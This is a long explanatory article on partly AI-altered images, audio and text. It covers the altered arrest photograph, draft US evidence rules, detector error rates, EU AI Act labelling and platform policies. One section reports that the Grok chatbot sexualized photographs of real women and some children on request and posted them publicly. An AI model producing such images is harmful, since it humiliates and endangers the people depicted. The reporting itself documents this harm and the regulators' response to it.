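None of the edits re-rendered the whole picture, though editing tools that work from a written request often do. Pixel differences are much less useful after a full re-render, as *SIGMA*'s comparison of masks showed. A person comparing the original with the edited picture could still notice what had changed.

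### The altered arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026, Homeland Security secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, after a protest at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota. Levy Armstrong's expression in it is blank. Half an hour later, the White House posted a version in which she is weeping, without disclosing the change, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* adds that the picture had no watermark or other indication of editing, presumably meaning visible ones.

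Automated checks gave useful but less complete evidence. The Intercept (2026) reported that Google's SynthID check first identified the picture as altered with Google's AI tools, but gave different results in later tests. According to the digital rights group EFF, the New York Times ran both versions through a commercial detector, which classified Noem's copy as real and found signs of manipulation in the other. The newspaper also produced pictures nearly identical to the altered version by asking Gemini and Grok to edit Noem's copy.

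Comparing the two copies showed what had changed. Lead Stories' *Nekima Levy Armstrong was not visibly crying when arrested by FBI* (2026) overlaid them and found the same background, the same officer and the same pixelated blur over the officer's face. Because somebody had added the blur on a computer, its presence in both pictures suggests that they came from the same file and not from two moments of the arrest. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* also describes Armstrong's face as the only apparent difference.

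An overlay can't show which of two copies is the original, because the differences look the same either way. In this case, other evidence settled the question. Noem's version appeared first, and a lawyer for Levy Armstrong who witnessed the arrest told The Intercept that Levy Armstrong had been calm. Levy Armstrong also released her own video of the arrest, according to Fortune (2026). When critics objected to the altered picture, a White House official replied that "the memes will continue", according to NOTUS, and did not defend the picture as genuine.

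## Partly altered evidence in court

The White House never had to defend its picture of a weeping Nekima Levy Armstrong. In a trial, anyone who offered such a picture as evidence would have to authenticate it, meaning show that it is what they claim it is, and the other side could object. The US federal rules on authentication date from 1975, long before anyone could alter a photograph by typing a request.

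### The low threshold of Rule 901(a)

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item (the proponent) must produce some evidence that the item is what the party claims it is. The judge decides only whether that evidence would allow a reasonable jury to find the claim true. The jury then decides whether it is true, after hearing the other side (the opponent). A judge who thinks a photograph is probably fake should therefore still admit it if reasonable people could disagree.

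The simplest way to meet this standard is through a witness with knowledge. In a hypothetical case, a bar manager testifies that a photograph of a fight shows her bar and her staff on the night in question. All of that is true, but somebody has used AI to put a bottle in the defendant's hand. She recognises the scene and vouches for the picture honestly, although she never noticed what the defendant was holding. She might have spotted a door on the wrong side in a wholly invented picture, but here the genuine surroundings help to authenticate the false detail.

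If no witness saw the scene, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the proponent instead describe the system that produced the recording and show that it gives accurate results. This is common with surveillance cameras. But evidence that a camera works properly doesn't show what happened to the file after somebody exported it.

### The working draft of Rule 901(c)

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a stricter procedure for disputes over generative AI. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, and Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the text as it stood in May. It applies when a party claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part", so it covers partial edits. This is how it compares with the existing rule:

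| Step | Who must act | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a), for any item | Proponent | Enough for a reasonable jury to find the item authentic |
| Draft Rule 901(c)(1) | Opponent | Enough for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of it |
| Draft Rule 901(c)(2), if the opponent succeeds | Proponent | That the item is more likely than not authentic, in the judge's view |

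At one point, the report's summary puts the burden of proving authenticity at the last step on the *opponent*. This is evidently a mistake, because the draft rule and its explanatory note both put that burden on the proponent, and the opponent is arguing that the item is fake.

The last step matters when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a recording is authentic. The judge would probably have to admit it under Rule 901(a), because a reasonable jury could find it authentic, but would exclude it under the draft.

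The bar manager's testimony would no longer be enough either. According to the note, a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because the witness may sincerely believe that a deepfake is genuine. The proponent would need evidence about the bottle itself, such as the original file from the phone, a second photograph from another angle or testimony from somebody who saw the defendant's hand.

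The opponent must also give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise. The draft applies to items that normally need no witness to authenticate them, such as newspapers. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a September version adds that the rule does not apply when a party offers a deepfake to prove that it is one. If an item passes the judge's test, the opponent could still challenge it before the jury.

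Brinsa, a commentator on AI, also lists eight facts that Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has suggested as support for the opponent's first showing:

- missing or unusual metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artifacts
- a copy offered without the native file
- gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- glitches in the sound or its synchronization
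- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item.

Brinsa points out that at most two of these describe what a person can see or hear in the item itself. Several also occur in authentic files. A photograph sent through a messaging app has usually lost its metadata and gained compression artifacts, and the recipient may have no native file to offer. Independent evidence that contradicts the disputed detail is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on a detector.

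### Where the draft fits partial edits badly

The draft doesn't define "authentic" for an item that is mostly genuine. Under Rule 901(a), authenticity depends on what the proponent claims the item is. If the claim is "this photograph shows the car park on 3 May", a picture from which AI has removed a passer-by could still be authentic. The note to the draft, however, describes the proponent's task as showing that the item is "not a deepfake", which is harder to do for a picture with any generated content. The two standards could give different results for Ro Khanna's football photograph, because AI had changed part of it but the scene was real.

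The draft rule covers only changes made with generative AI, although an editor can also reverse the meaning of a recording by splicing in a genuine word from elsewhere. Comparing a file with its original can prove that somebody changed a detail without showing what tool they used. An opponent with that proof could defeat the item under ordinary rules, but might not be able to use the new procedure. The committee wants advice on whether the rule should cover all AI, but that still wouldn't include a conventional splice. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, the narrower wording was deliberate, because generative AI is the technology capable of making such fakes.

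### Claims that genuine evidence is fake

The opponent must make the first showing so that the court and the proponent don't spend time and money on a bare claim of "deepfake". The draft doesn't directly address the broader problem known as the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake and benefit from the doubt. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian litigators expect both more deepfake evidence and more such accusations against real evidence.

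Furman's report argues that existing rules can deal with the general version of this tactic. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a refusal to let the defence show the jury how easily text messages can be faked. The demonstration had no connection to the messages in that case, and Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence that would mainly confuse or prejudice the jury. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer had told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the court set aside the judgment in the defendant's favour. Federal judges seem to apply the same principle to objections. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from a 2026 survey of judges that an objection consisting only of the word "deepfake" would fail in most federal courtrooms.

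A harmless partial edit makes the problem more awkward, because the accusation is partly true. If a phone app has used AI to sharpen a witness's photograph, an opponent could run a watermark check, get a correct positive result and argue that the whole picture is unreliable. The opponent could also cite the phrase "in part" in the draft, which, read literally, makes any generated region a reason for an inquiry. A judge might be able to reject the argument based on the word "fabricated", because sharpening a scene is different from inventing one. The draft would be clearer if it required the alleged fabrication to affect what the proponent wants to prove.

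### Why the committee is waiting

In May 2026 the committee decided not to propose Rule 901(c) for now. Furman's report explains that, despite extensive commentary, there were few examples of courts having to deal with possible deepfakes. Making a rule takes years, so the committee wants a finished text it can bring forward quickly if the problem grows. The agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for that meeting describes the draft as "prepared, but not approved" after work at six earlier meetings.

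The committee also relied on a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Brinsa reports that in January 2026 the centre surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and the judges of two specialised courts. It received 931 responses, a 45% response rate. Fifteen respondents, about 1.6%, said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of the fifteen had seen it happen once. The law firm Baker Botts adds that a majority favoured a rule, but does not make clear whether it means a majority of all respondents or only of the fifteen.

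The survey supports the view that such disputes are rare in federal courts, but not that fakes are rare. It counts only challenges, so it misses every altered item that nobody questioned, and partial edits are the most likely to go unquestioned. It also leaves out state courts, which hear most family cases. Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who called those cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

One survey response described a fake that nobody challenged in time. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to a person's indictment in a federal court in Texas. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket. The fabrication became public only when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice, and it is not known whether the informant used generative AI. Brinsa notes that nothing in the public record suggests a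 forensic examination exposed the material, and that the committee heard of it only because a judge mentioned it.

The committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026, with a panel of technical experts. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the event's purpose as deciding whether the draft rules on AI are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she didn't believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future, a warning that led IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Her prediction concerns finding traces in a file, and it doesn't apply to comparing the file with an original or questioning the person who made it.

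Brinsa's account, published five days after the meeting, mentions no decision on Rule 901(c). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Rule 901(a) therefore still governs, and 901(c) is at most a guide to how a cautious judge might handle a dispute.

### When a localizer's map is expert evidence

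A map marking the defendant's hand as generated is in effect an opinion about how the image was produced. If a forensic examiner presents the map in court, Rule 702 on expert testimony applies. The party calling the examiner must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. A party who offers the map to challenge the photograph therefore has to prove that the map is reliable.

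The position is less clear if a legal assistant uploads the photograph to a website and prints the result, because nobody in the courtroom can then explain the method. The committee drafted Rule 707 for this situation. The rule would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that no expert presents, if the same output from a person would count as expert testimony. The revised draft adds that the proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system produced the result. A court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

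The more than 70 written comments on the first version of Rule 707 were split on whether courts needed it yet and whether an expert should always be required. The committee revised the text in May 2026 but didn't publish it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until one does, a party might try to introduce a detector's output under Rule 901(b)(9), which requires only evidence that a system produces accurate results. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a law review article, the committee doesn't intend AI output to be admitted that way because the threshold is lower than Rule 702's.

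The strict standard applies to what the jury may consider. Under Rule 104(a), a judge deciding whether to admit an item isn't bound by the rules of evidence, except those on privilege. The judge could therefore probably consider a localizer's map when deciding whether the opponent has made the first showing under the 901(c) draft, even if the map were too unreliable for the jury. The draft doesn't address this.

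Some comparisons need no AI and little expertise. If someone lays two copies of a photograph over each other, jurors can see the difference themselves. The party offering the comparison mainly has to prove where each copy came from.

### What the error rates would have to show

The note to draft Rule 707 lists questions for the judge. Here they are with what they would mean for a localizer:

| Question in the committee's note | Applied to a localizer |
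|---|---|
| Is the training data representative? | Did it include recent editing tools and genuine files like the one in the case? |
| Has anyone validated the process in similar circumstances? | Did the tests use edits of a similar size, and files that had been through the same app or compression? |
| Can others reproduce or audit the output? | Did the examiner keep the file, the software version and the threshold? |
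| Have independent evaluators tested it? | Are there results from anyone besides the developer? |
| Does the other side know how it works? | Can the other side's expert run it, or is it a closed commercial service? |

Google's detector would have had trouble with the third question in the Levy Armstrong case, where it gave different answers at different times.

The usual benchmark scores, F1 and IoU, are not enough to answer the second question because they leave out genuine files. A court would need to know how often the localizer marks anything in a genuine file of this kind, how often it finds an edit of this kind, and how often its mark falls in the right place. These rates are meaningless if an examiner adjusts the threshold until the localizer marks the hand, so someone must set the threshold before examining the disputed file.

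The number of test files matters as well. If a localizer makes no false alarms on 60 genuine files, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%, because a localizer with that rate would pass all 60 about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, supporting a claim of under 1% takes about 300 genuine files without a false alarm. The files must also be independent, so 300 frames from one video would not be enough.

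### What a positive result is worth

Even good error rates don't give the probability that a particular file has been edited. Suppose, with invented figures, that a localizer marks 70% of edited files and 5% of genuine ones, and that 2% of files like the one in dispute are edited. Of 10,000 such files, 200 are edited and 9,800 are genuine. The localizer marks 140 of the edited files and 490 of the genuine ones. The chance that a marked file is edited is therefore

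140 / (140 + 490) ≈ 22%

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate passes 95% of genuine files. The jury needs to know the chance that a flagged file is edited, and a witness who gave 95% as that chance would be making a serious mistake.

The result does count for something, since it raises the probability from 2% to 22%. The ratio 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, called the likelihood ratio, measures its strength. A mark multiplies the odds that the file is edited by 14, whatever the odds were beforehand. The final probability depends heavily on the starting one, or prior:

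| Chance of an edit before the test | After a mark | After no mark |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 61% | 3% |
| 30% | 86% | 12% |
| 50% | 93% | 24% |

A mark makes an edit more likely than not only if the prior is above about 7%. A prior of 2% might suit a random phone photograph, but it is probably too low for a file that the other side disputes for a good reason, such as a missing original or a witness who remembers the defendant's hands being empty. No survey gives a prior for litigation, so an expert would do better to report the likelihood ratio and leave the rest to the judge and jury.

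Such figures could also determine the procedure under draft Rule 901(c). With a 2% prior and no other evidence, a mark leaves a 78% chance that the file is genuine, so it is hard to see how a reasonable person could find fabrication more likely than not. With a 30% prior, the opponent would easily make the first showing, and the proponent would need strong evidence to overcome it.

The location of a mark can strengthen the evidence. Suppose the opponent says in advance that the bottle is fake, and the localizer marks the hand holding it. If the localizer marks that spot in only 1% of genuine files but in 70% of files with an edit there, the likelihood ratio is 70, which raises a 2% prior probability of an edit there to 59%. This works only if the opponent named the spot before seeing the map. The 1% must also come from photographs of people holding things, since localizers may favour the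 kinds of object that people tend to edit, as Kumar and colleagues' method did on unedited photographs.

A second localizer will often repeat the first one's false alarm if both react to the same feature, such as a phone's portrait blur. If the two had the same error rates and their errors were independent, marks from both would raise a 2% prior to 80%, but shared errors make the second mark weaker evidence. Evidence can also be counted twice through the prior. If an opponent grew suspicious because a hand looked odd, and the localizer responded to the same oddness, the opponent can't use it both to raise the prior and as a mark on the map.

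### From a located edit to the disputed fact

Suppose now that everyone accepts the location of an edit. Its importance still depends on what the parties are arguing about. Take an invented photograph of a collision at a junction, used in one case to prove that the light was red and in another to prove whose car was there:

| Edited area | Was the light red? | Whose car was it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | No direct effect | No direct effect |
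| Traffic light | Decisive | No direct effect |
| Number plate | No direct effect | Decisive |
| Empty pavement | Depends on what was there | Depends on what was there |

The last row is the most difficult. AI may have replaced a litter bin or a witness to the crash with pavement, and the mask only shows where the new pavement is. The shop photograph with the missing vehicles was a case of this kind, because it was supposed to prove the state of the ground that had been filled in.

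The table applies only if the rest of the picture is intact. If the tool regenerated the whole image, every character on the number plate is a reconstruction, so an examiner needs to rule out full regeneration before anyone relies on fine detail outside the edit. The same applies to a recording that has been through a neural codec, particularly if the dispute is about who is speaking.

A map showing one edit doesn't show that the unmarked areas are authentic. A localizer that finds 70% of edits misses the rest, and someone who altered the sky in a photo could also have altered the traffic light. Who made the edit and why therefore matter even when the located change is trivial. There is good reason to suspect the rest of the image if a party secretly changed one detail, but little if a phone automatically smoothed the sky.

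A judge who accepts that only part of an item is unreliable need not exclude all of it. Under Rule 105, the judge can admit evidence for one purpose but not another, so a jury could use the photograph to see where the cars stopped but not to judge the colour of the light. The party could also cover the altered area, as Khanna did when he reposted his picture. Producing the original file is better than either. Rule 1003 normally lets a party use a duplicate instead of the original, but not if there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or if using the duplicate would be unfair. If the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the value of what remains, the judge can exclude the whole item under Rule 403.

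### Acknowledged AI changes

Courts have also dealt with alterations that nobody concealed. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in Washington State, the defence offered a bystander's phone video of a shooting that had been enhanced with AI software. The trial judge excluded the enhanced version. The software had added detail absent from the source recording, using a method that the judge found opaque and that the forensic video community had not accepted. Washington requires general acceptance of a scientific method, which is a different test from the federal one in Rule 702.

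The judge didn't need a map of the altered pixels, since the enhancement affected the whole picture and the source video was available for comparison. There was also no dispute about fabrication of the kind that draft Rule 901(c) addresses. In a federal court, the objection would more naturally fall under Rule 702, or Rule 707 if it takes effect, because the party would be relying on software to estimate what a blurry recording showed. Disclosing the use of AI therefore changes the legal question from whether the item is authentic to whether the method is reliable.

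Canadian law distinguishes alteration from accuracy more directly. The Canada Evidence Act has a threshold for electronic documents much like that of Rule 901(a), requiring evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it is purported to be. In *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), a case about a video of a prison assault, the Alberta Court of Appeal held that the prosecution didn't have to prove that nobody had altered the recording. The court looked instead at how accurately it represented the events. Under that approach, a video with a harmless background edit could still be admitted, but a changed hand could keep it out even if every other pixel came from the camera.

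## Moderating and labelling partly altered content

Platforms have to deal with millions of posts, usually by attaching a short label to some of them, whereas a court can hear witnesses about a single photograph. For partial edits, a label that only reports whether somebody used AI can be accurate and still tell readers very little. The 2024 paper *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, which concerns EU law, gives the example of software that removes dust spots from a photograph without human intervention. Such a label would be the same for this edit as for a replaced face.

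Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 photographs have AI retouching of the first kind, and another 20 have a deceptive AI edit. Labelling every AI-edited photograph would produce 2,020 correct labels, but only about 1% of the labelled photographs would be deceptive. Readers would have good reason to ignore the labels.

### What platforms have tried

In May 2024, Meta began to put a "Made with AI" label on pictures when the file carried a standard signal from an AI tool or the person posting declared AI use. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. In July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September, it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI tools had only edited, and kept it visible on content that it identified as fully generated. This helped the photographers, but it also made the label harder to find on content in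 which AI tools had swapped a face.

Other platforms based their rules on what an edit does. From March 2024, YouTube required creators to declare realistic content in which AI or other software made a real person appear to say or do something, or altered footage of a real event. Beauty filters, colour adjustment and background blur were exempt. TikTok required labels on realistic AI content and distinguished significant AI edits from minor corrections. X prohibited manipulated media that could deceive people and cause harm, including genuine media shown out of context. These rules fit partial edits better than Meta's first label did, but they depend heavily on users declaring their edits honestly.

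Running a detector on every upload would not fill the gap. In the test by Yu and colleagues, the visual detectors wrongly flagged 11.6% of genuine photographs on average, and Gemini-3.8-Flash flagged 1.6%. If 5% of a million uploads were AI-made or AI-edited, a detector with Gemini's error rates would label about 45,000 pictures, a third of them genuine. With the visual detectors' average rates, 89% of the labelled pictures would be genuine. Even a correct label would not distinguish retouching from deception, because the general-purpose models were prompted to count AI enhancement as a positive case.

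### Marking and labelling under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the companies that provide AI tools and the people who use them professionally, whom the Act calls deployers. A provider must put a machine-readable mark in its tool's output and provide a way to detect it. A deployer must disclose a deep fake, which the Act defines as AI-generated or AI-altered media that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A mark that viewers can't see doesn't satisfy the deployer's duty.

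Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but tools already on the market didn't have to mark their output until 2 December. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, this postponement came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July. Deployers got no such delay, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and adds that content published before August doesn't need a label now.

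The Act exempts tools from marking when they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. In July the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on where these exemptions end. An edit stops being standard when it materially changes the content's meaning, style or intent, and no threshold of area or number of words applies. This is how the guidelines treat some partial edits:

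| Edit | Must the tool mark the output? | Must a professional publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dust or red-eye | No | No |
| Blurring faces | No | Probably not |
| Removing a passer-by from the background | Only if it changes the meaning | Usually not, but more likely in a news photograph |
| Replacing a face in a real photograph | Yes | Yes, if the result appears authentic |
| Adding realistic speech in a real person's voice | Yes | Yes, if the result appears authentic |
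| Summarizing a newspaper's report on a council decision | Yes | Yes, unless the text has had human review and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| Translating such a report | No | Apparently yes, with the same exception |

The second and third columns can differ because the marking rule depends on how much the tool changed, while the labelling rule depends on whether the audience would be misled, regardless of any intent to deceive. The audience and setting matter for labelling, so a new background may be harmless in a car advertisement if it doesn't misrepresent the car, but heavy editing of the background in a journalistic photograph may need a label.

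Ro Khanna's football photograph carried a SynthID watermark, although the law probably did not require a tool that blurred the family photos to mark the picture, because the guidelines list blurring faces as standard editing. The exemption lets providers mark more than they must, and marking everything is simpler than judging each edit. A provider cannot easily tell whether someone removing a parked car wants a tidier holiday picture or false proof that a fire exit is clear. Machine-readable marks will therefore probably continue to appear on many harmless edits, and a platform that turns every mark into a visible label would repeat Meta's mistake.

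The line between edits that require marking and those that don't is also hard to draw consistently. The law firm Covington's summary of the draft guidelines listed AI translation and the colouring of black-and-white images among the changes that required marking, but the final text exempts both. The draft counted removing an object as substantive, while the final text does so only if the removal changes the meaning and substance of the content.

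Publishers of satire must still disclose a deep fake, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter rule applies only if the satire is evident to viewers, and a work that is both informative and creative falls under the ordinary labelling rule. The White House official who answered criticism of the altered arrest photograph by referring to "memes" would have had difficulty showing that the satire was evident, because the picture looked like a record of a real arrest.

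Article 50 does not cover several kinds of partial edit. Its labelling duty applies to professional use, so an ordinary user who alters a holiday photograph usually has no duty to label it. According to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), which is based on the draft guidelines, a platform that merely hosts other people's posts is generally not a deployer. The article also does not cover a genuine word spliced in without AI. Very large platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks. The Act suggests prominently marking deceptive media as one measure, whatever technology made the change.

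### The code of practice and its "modified" icon

A voluntary code of practice offers companies a way to show that they comply with Article 50. Its first draft, published in December 2025, required deployers to sort content into two classes. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from the legal publisher Mondaq, describes these as content with no human-authored element and content that is AI-assisted or AI-manipulated. The second class included both summaries of human text and replaced faces and voices, so a reader who saw "AI-assisted" would have learned little about how AI had been used.

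The second draft, published in March 2026, dropped the two classes (European Commission, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelking*). The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), came out on 10 June and restored part of the distinction as an option. It offers free icons reading "AI generated" and "AI modified", and a plain "AI" icon that can link to more information. The law firm Philip Lee gives two examples for the "modified" icon: an authentic photograph in which AI has swapped in a politician's face, and a real photograph of an empty flat that AI has furnished.

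The wording of the code determines how much a reader will learn about a partial edit:

| Measure | Status in the code |
|---|---|
| Show "AI" on a deep fake | Required |
| State whether AI generated or modified it | Encouraged |
| State what AI modified, such as a face | Encouraged |
| Keep the label on screen during the altered part of a video | Encouraged where possible |
| Label only the AI-written part of a text | Allowed where appropriate |

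A signatory can therefore comply by putting the same two-letter label on a real photograph with a swapped face and on a wholly invented scene. The information that would help most with a partial edit is optional, and it will often sit in a second layer that readers have to open and that screenshots won't preserve.

If somebody cuts out the altered part of a video and reposts it, a label shown during that part stays with the clip, whereas one shown only at the start of the video is lost. The code requires a label at the beginning of the video and, where possible, at regular intervals. For audio without a screen, a disclaimer is spoken at the start and, where appropriate, repeated during long recordings.

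Around 190 organizations had signed the code by 31 July, according to Paul, Weiss. Signing shows that an organization intends to follow the code, but not how well it labels partial edits.

California's AI Transparency Act is narrower, covering image, video and audio tools with more than a million monthly users but not text. Providers must offer a free tool that reports whether their own system created or altered a file, and let users add a visible label. They must also put a hidden disclosure in content that the system "created", giving the date of creation or alteration where feasible. This wording doesn't make clear how much an authentic photograph must change before it counts as created. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start to 2 August 2026 and, from 2027, requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find in files. Neither the California law nor Article 50 requires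 a tool to record which region it changed.

### Sexualized edits of real people

When somebody turns an ordinary photograph into a sexualized image, the authentic part makes it harmful, because people who know the person will recognize them, and the person didn't consent. A label saying that AI made the rest doesn't undo the humiliation or stop anyone from using the image for harassment. The European Commission therefore warns that a label doesn't affect whether a deep fake is illegal, and that Article 50 doesn't permit anyone to make or share unlawful intimate images.

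The largest public case involved Grok, the chatbot built into X. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to sexualize photographs of women and, in some cases, children, and it posted the results publicly. On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's replies. Days later, it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

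Regulators acted before X had finished. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one two days later. On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which can examine whether a company assessed the risks before it released a feature.

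No detector could have helped much, because everyone already knew that Grok had made the edits. The effective measures were refusing the requests and removing the images. A platform should therefore not delay removal for a forensic finding or reject a complaint because a localizer marks no edited region.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, mostly follows this logic. It makes knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people without consent a crime, subject to conditions that differ for adults and children. It covers authentic images and "digital forgeries", which include altered versions of authentic pictures. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host user content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted doesn't have to prove how the image was made.

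Partial edits still raise two difficulties. A forgery must be indistinguishable from an authentic picture to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole, so a crude edit might fall outside the definition even if the person's face is clearly recognizable. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, but a cropped or altered copy is no longer identical, so finding it would require a fingerprint that tolerates changes.

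### Partly AI-written text

Article 50 applies to AI-generated or AI-altered text only if somebody publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include at least fact-checking, so a spelling check isn't enough.

One of the European Commission's examples is a lifestyle article that compares the effects of diets on a disease and has parts altered by AI. An editor who has approved an article can also lose the exception for reviewed text if a model then makes substantive changes, even to a single passage, because the earlier review no longer covers the text.

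The marking rule exempts grammar correction and minor polishing that preserve substance, meaning and style, but not paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning. The polished paragraph about the closed pool would probably need a mark, because it shifted the blame to the council. EditLens measures the size of an edit, so its score could understate the importance of a single added word of blame.

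Journals draw a similar line for their authors. Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, doesn't require authors to declare AI help with readability, grammar and tone, but it treats generating content differently. The policy relies on authors to say what they did, which a detector can't establish from the finished text. Las Vergnas goes further in his own article by listing his uses of ChatGPT, which included discussion, structuring, language revision and translation. He accepts responsibility for the content and links to the main conversation in a public archive. He also recognizes that such records are partial and don't prove that the author controlled the work, and he doesn't want institutions to turn them into compulsory surveillance.

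Schools face a harder problem because a student who broke the rules has a reason not to declare it. Las Vergnas notes that Turnitin, whose software many universities use, cautions against basing a decision against a student solely on its AI-writing report. He adds that the developer of Pangram, another detector, lists AI translations and reference sections as outside the product's scope. A student who writes an essay in one language and translates it with AI could therefore be judged by a tool that wasn't built to assess translations.

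Australian Catholic University is an example of what can go wrong with AI detection. Australia's ABC reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university disputed the total. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation, and threw out any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

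That safeguard prevented uncorroborated scores from leading to penalties, but it applied after the accusation, and some students spent months under investigation with their results withheld. It would be better to look for other evidence first, such as drafts or a conversation with the student about the argument, and open a case only if that evidence supports the suspicion. The dismissal rate doesn't measure Turnitin's false-positive rate, because some dismissed students may have used AI and some who accepted a penalty may not have.

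### How readers interpret a label

The European Commission tested icon designs with people in several member states before it published the code. Icons with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity than those without. Respondents said that explicit text made it clearer what AI had done. The annex to the code gives no sample size or scores. Noticing the word "modified" also doesn't tell viewers which part of a picture to distrust.

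When the European Commission (2026) released the second draft, its drafters referred to research suggesting that an interactive layer with details of the manipulation could improve trustworthiness. They made the layer optional because not every deployer had the technology for it. Under the final code, the purpose of any of these labels is to inform people about AI's role, not to vouch for the content.

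Experiments with news headlines suggest that a bare label leads readers to assume too much AI involvement. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, whether they were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants were sceptical largely because they assumed AI had written the headlines entirely, without human supervision. If viewers treat photographs in the same way, labelling a retouched picture "AI" will reduce their trust in it more than the retouching justifies.

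Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled content. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that attaching warnings to some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. Participants seemed to take the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline. Outlining the edited part of a photograph could similarly make people more likely to believe the rest of it, although the experiment compared separate headlines, not parts of one item.

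This effect would matter because localizers miss edits. Suppose a picture contains two edits and a localizer has a 70% chance of finding each, independently of the other. It would outline both in 49% of such pictures, one in 42% and neither in 9%. Among the pictures with any outline, 46% would therefore also contain an unmarked edit, which the outline would make viewers more likely to overlook.

### Which rule makes which mistake

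A platform or regulator could require a label whenever somebody used an AI tool, when the edit covers enough of the item, or when it changes the meaning. It could also show the edited region and let readers judge. This is what each rule would do, taking 10% as the threshold for area and assuming that the rule has accurate information:

| Case | AI tool used | Over 10% changed | Meaning changed | Show the region |
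|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust removed from a landscape | Label | No label | No label | A few dots |
| Real scene sharpened by a tool that regenerates every pixel | Label | Label | No label, unless a detail changed | The whole frame |
| Tears added to a small face | Label | No label | Label | The face |
| Vehicles removed from a photograph of a shop | Label | Depends on their size | Label | Empty ground |
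| "Won" replaced with a genuine recording of "stole" | No label | No label | Label | One word |
| Genuine photograph with a false date | No label | No label | No label | Nothing |

The rule based on the tools used is the easiest to automate, because watermarks and provenance records can show that a tool handled the file. Its main error is flagging harmless work, and it also misses deceptive edits made without AI.

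Labelling only edits above a minimum size would remove many false alarms. However, it would miss a replaced word in a one-minute recording or an altered total on an invoice, and would still label a harmless regeneration of a whole picture.

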